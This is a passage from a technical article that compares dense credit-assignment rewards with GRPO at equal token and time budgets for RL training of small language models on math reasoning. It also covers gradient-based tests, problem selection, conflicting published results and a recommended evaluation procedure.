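These comparisons stop when the faster method has used up its tokens. In another study with the 768-token limit, Singh and colleagues trained four variants for about 1.3 hours, the time GRPO needed to use up its own budget. One variant also trained on the continuations. Another used only value differences as advantages, as VinePPO does, and took four optimizer steps per batch.

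| Variant | Difference from GRPO at equal training time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| four continuations per cut | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 |
| one continuation per cut | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 |
| VinePPO-style, four steps per batch | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| two continuations per cut, also trained on | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 |

None of the methods beat GRPO, but two came close. The result with one continuation per cut is compatible with a small gain over GRPO. Training on the continuations did worst because its updates took 78% of the training time.

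A learned critic needs no continuations. This study used a linear model that predicted the chance of success from the policy's internal activations. At equal tokens, assigning credit from changes in the critic's predictions gave accuracy 0.4 points below GRPO's, while using the predictions only as a baseline gave accuracy 0.7 points above GRPO's. The critic added almost a quarter to training time, and at equal time the two versions scored 1.2 and 0.7 points below GRPO, respectively.

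### Why the continuations didn't pay

A rough calculation suggests that the loss at equal tokens is not peculiar to this setup. Suppose that a trainer makes $n$ evenly spaced cuts with $k$ continuations at each, that ideal credit is spread evenly over the answer, and that all tokens have gradients of similar size. Uniform credit gives each token an average squared credit of $\text{Var}(R)$. With value differences, the average is

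$$\frac{1 + n/k}{n+1}\,\text{Var}(R)$$

The 1 in the numerator is the true squared credit, which adds up to $\text{Var}(R)$ over the answer, and $n/k$ comes from sampling error. The number of generated tokens grows by a factor of $1 + kn/2$. Five cuts with four continuations reduce the noise to 0.375 of its level under uniform credit but require 11 times as many tokens, so reaching the same precision takes about four times as many tokens. The product of the two factors is above 1 for every $n$ and $k$ and doesn't depend on the answer's length.

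Zhang conjectures in a survey that as answers get longer, finer credit becomes a better use of compute than sampling extra answers. For methods that discard their continuations, the calculation supports this only if a few steps decide the outcome and the cuts fall close to those steps. The conjecture is more plausible for critics, which need no extra text, and it fits the gains Wei and colleagues found with PPO on long terminal tasks.

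Noise may not have been the main limit in these runs, though. With the Adam optimizer, the learning rate largely sets the size of each step, and all the methods used the same rate, so 50 updates can't move a policy as far as 584. In a pilot with three runs per setting, taking four optimizer steps per batch raised the Monte Carlo reward's accuracy by 7.7 points and lowered GRPO's by 5.9. Dropping the uniform part of the credit, which should remove most of the noise, made almost no difference (25.8% versus 26.0%). Singh and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate separately for each method, so the dense reward might have lost by less with its own tuned rate. Much higher rates would not have worked, since ten times the rate degraded every method over the full token budget.

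### Testing the gradient before training

A full comparison takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to judge a dense reward from a single batch. Singh and colleagues examined two such tests. Both compare the reward's update with a separate estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy.

The alignment test uses only the part of the update that plain GRPO couldn't have produced by reweighting whole answers. Changing the weight of answer C from the four-answer example scales the contribution of all its tokens to the update together, so no choice of answer weights can reward its sound tokens and penalize its mistake. With eight answers, the updates that reweighting can produce span at most eight dimensions, while the model has more than a billion parameters. The test removes the components in that space from both the update and the reference gradient, then takes the cosine of the angle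 between what remains.

The Monte Carlo reward scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Shuffling the same credits within each answer reduced the score to −0.01, so the test detects whether credit falls on the right tokens. A simplified version of PRIME's implicit reward also scored −0.01.

But a reward can pass this test and still make a policy much less accurate. In a separate experiment with 32 updates and ten times the learning rate, adding the Monte Carlo reward at low weights changed accuracy by less than 3 points either way. At a weight of 5, accuracy ended 12.4 points below GRPO's. The alignment stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, so the direction was still right. But the policy moved about 30 times as far from its starting point in KL divergence as it did at the low weights. One possible reason is that Adam takes larger steps when the signal is cleaner, so a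 cleaner signal may need a lower learning rate.

The efficiency test also takes noise into account. Let $u$ be the update and $h$ the estimated gradient of accuracy. If $L$ bounds the curvature of the objective, a step of size $\eta$ along $u$ gains about

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\langle u, h\rangle - \frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2$$

With the best step size, this comes to $1/(2L)$ times the efficiency:

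$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}\langle u, h\rangle)^2}{\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}$$

The reward with four continuations was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. The test also ranked one, two and four continuations in the same order as training did.

It was less reliable about the size of the effect. To predict accuracy from efficiency, Singh and colleagues assumed that a method with 0.45 times GRPO's efficiency learns as much from a million tokens as GRPO does from 450,000. The predictions were too high for all five rewards they checked, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. For the two critics, the predicted average leads during training were 2.0 and 0.9 points, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. The formula describes one step of ideal size from the initial policy, whereas training takes hundreds of steps at a preset learning rate. A trainer can use it to reject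 a reward that needs a lot of compute, but a predicted gain of a point or two is weak evidence of a real one.

### Choosing problems instead

Compute can also go into choosing which problems to train on. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. With groups of eight, this wastes 43% of groups if the policy solves the problem 10% of the time, but less than 1% if it solves the problem half the time. Before each update, Singh and colleagues had a small critic predict the success rate on 24 candidate problems, which requires generating no text. They then trained on the six problems with predicted rates closest to one half and two others chosen at random.

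At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Both equal-token gains persisted with new random seeds and on 1,543 other test problems. Choosing eight of the 24 candidates at random produced no clear gain. In a test on two Qwen3 models, DAPO's filter lowered accuracy by 1.8 points because the answers it discards count toward the budget.

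The other four models showed no clear gain on the same set of problems. Selection seems to help when the policy fails most of the candidate problems, because choosing those with a predicted success rate near 50% then favors easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the results of five of six further tests, although four of those five predictions were of no gain. The most direct evidence is that the gain disappeared for both models when selection instead targeted problems with a predicted success rate of 25%.

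The benefit is mostly faster learning. Selection reached GRPO's final accuracy with 22% fewer tokens, but for Qwen3-0.6B its lead shrank to 0.5 points when both methods trained for twice as long. Doubling GRPO's learning rate raised that model's accuracy by 1.9 points, as much as selection did. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the rate lowered accuracy by about three points, but starting at the doubled rate and reducing it to zero left GRPO only half a point behind selection.

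### Results that point the other way

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO needed less total time than PPO to reach PPO's best accuracy. This conflicts only slightly with the equal-time study, where the VinePPO-style variant trailed GRPO by about a point. Several differences could explain the conflict. Kazemnejad and colleagues mainly compared VinePPO with PPO, whose critic takes another 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model. They also started from models already fine-tuned on the task, placed cuts at reasoning steps instead of fixed positions, and took several optimizer steps per batch. The last difference may matter most, because extra steps helped the Monte Carlo reward so much in the pilot.

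*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports a larger gain for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on GSM8K with GRPO. Rewarding the share of steps whose calculations matched the reference solution gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for rewarding only the final answer. The dataset already included the step labels, so the reward required no extra generation. But the trainer reduced the matches to one number per answer, and every token in the answer received the same credit. This partial credit can distinguish a nearly right answer from a hopeless one, but the experiment doesn't test finer credit within an answer.

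Each setting was also run only once, so chance could explain why a reward with 10% weight on the steps scored 49.3%, lower than rewarding steps alone or final answers alone. Palandye and colleagues conclude that step rewards make reasoning more valid, but their check of 45 questions doesn't support this. After training on step rewards alone, 64% of steps matched the reference, compared with 77% after training on final answers and 79% before training.

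Process reward models also avoid continuations, since they score existing text. *PRPO* (2026) combines these scores with the outcome reward and reports 64.4% on MATH for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) centers the scores separately for right and wrong answers, so that a fluent wrong answer gains nothing when the reward model gives high scores overall. It reports consistent gains on several mathematics benchmarks.

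Singh and colleagues got the opposite result in a three-run pilot with a fixed 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Accuracy collapsed to about 4%, with or without the outcome reward. When the same reward model served only as a baseline, accuracy matched GRPO's. The runs that collapsed used the process version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, which adds up the normalized scores of all later steps. Summing step scores also caused the early collapse in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. How the trainer combines the scores probably explains more of this disagreement than compute does. In *PRPO*'s tests, simply averaging the step scores usually did worse than GRPO on AIME problems.

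The equal-compute results also cover a narrow range. The answers had at most 768 tokens, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics problems with numeric answers that a program can check almost without error. In a separate set of 43 runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, no dense reward beat GRPO either, but those runs didn't use equal compute. Answers of 10,000 tokens and unreliable verifiers haven't been tested with equal compute.

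### What papers leave out

Most published comparisons don't contain enough information to settle such conflicts. Zhang's survey checked the full text of 42 papers that propose credit-assignment methods.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| a comparison with credit for the whole answer or attempt | 40 |
| a test that isolates the credit rule | 39 |
| the same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 (partly in 21 more) |
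| the extra cost as a number | 21 (an indirect measure in 2 more) |
| repeated training runs | 10 |
| no measure of uncertainty at all | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs. Another seven papers in the sample repeated only the evaluation, which shows how precisely they measured one trained model but not whether a second training run would give similar results. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so the shares may differ in the wider literature. The survey recommends reporting total GPU-hours, average answer length and the variation across at least three runs.

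### A test procedure

The following test for a new credit rule draws on these results.

1. **Set both budgets in advance.** Count every generated token, including continuations and discarded answers, and measure training time on one type of GPU. Run the new method for as long as the baseline takes. The VinePPO-style variant was level with GRPO when the comparison stopped at the variant's own, shorter time, and fell behind later.

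2. **Tune both methods.** Try several learning rates and numbers of optimizer steps per batch for each method, using problems outside the test set. A uniform baseline with a poor learning rate can make almost any change look useful, and a new method may need a different rate from the baseline.

3. **Use a strict verifier.** With a lenient verifier, problem selection led GRPO by 2.1 points after twice the usual training. With a strict one, the lead on the same twelve seeds was 0.1 points. Under the lenient verifier, GRPO had more often stopped boxing its answers, which made the rival method look better.

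4. **Pair the seeds.** Give both methods the same sequence of problems and the same evaluation settings under each seed, and analyze the difference for each pair. If these differences have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in one of the selection studies, detecting a true gain of one point 80% of the time takes about 20 pairs. A gain of three points takes about five. A one-point gain over six seeds for Qwen3-1.7B disappeared when Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with 18 new ones.

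5. **Shuffle the credit.** Next to the runs with uniform credit, train a third group with the new method's credits permuted within each answer, as Baumann and colleagues did.

6. **Report accuracy by answer length.** Sort the test problems by how long the untrained model's answers are, and use the same groups for every method. If each method's own answers define the groups, a method that writes longer answers gets a different set of problems in each group. Report the share of answers that hit the length limit as well, because a policy can gain many points just by learning to finish.
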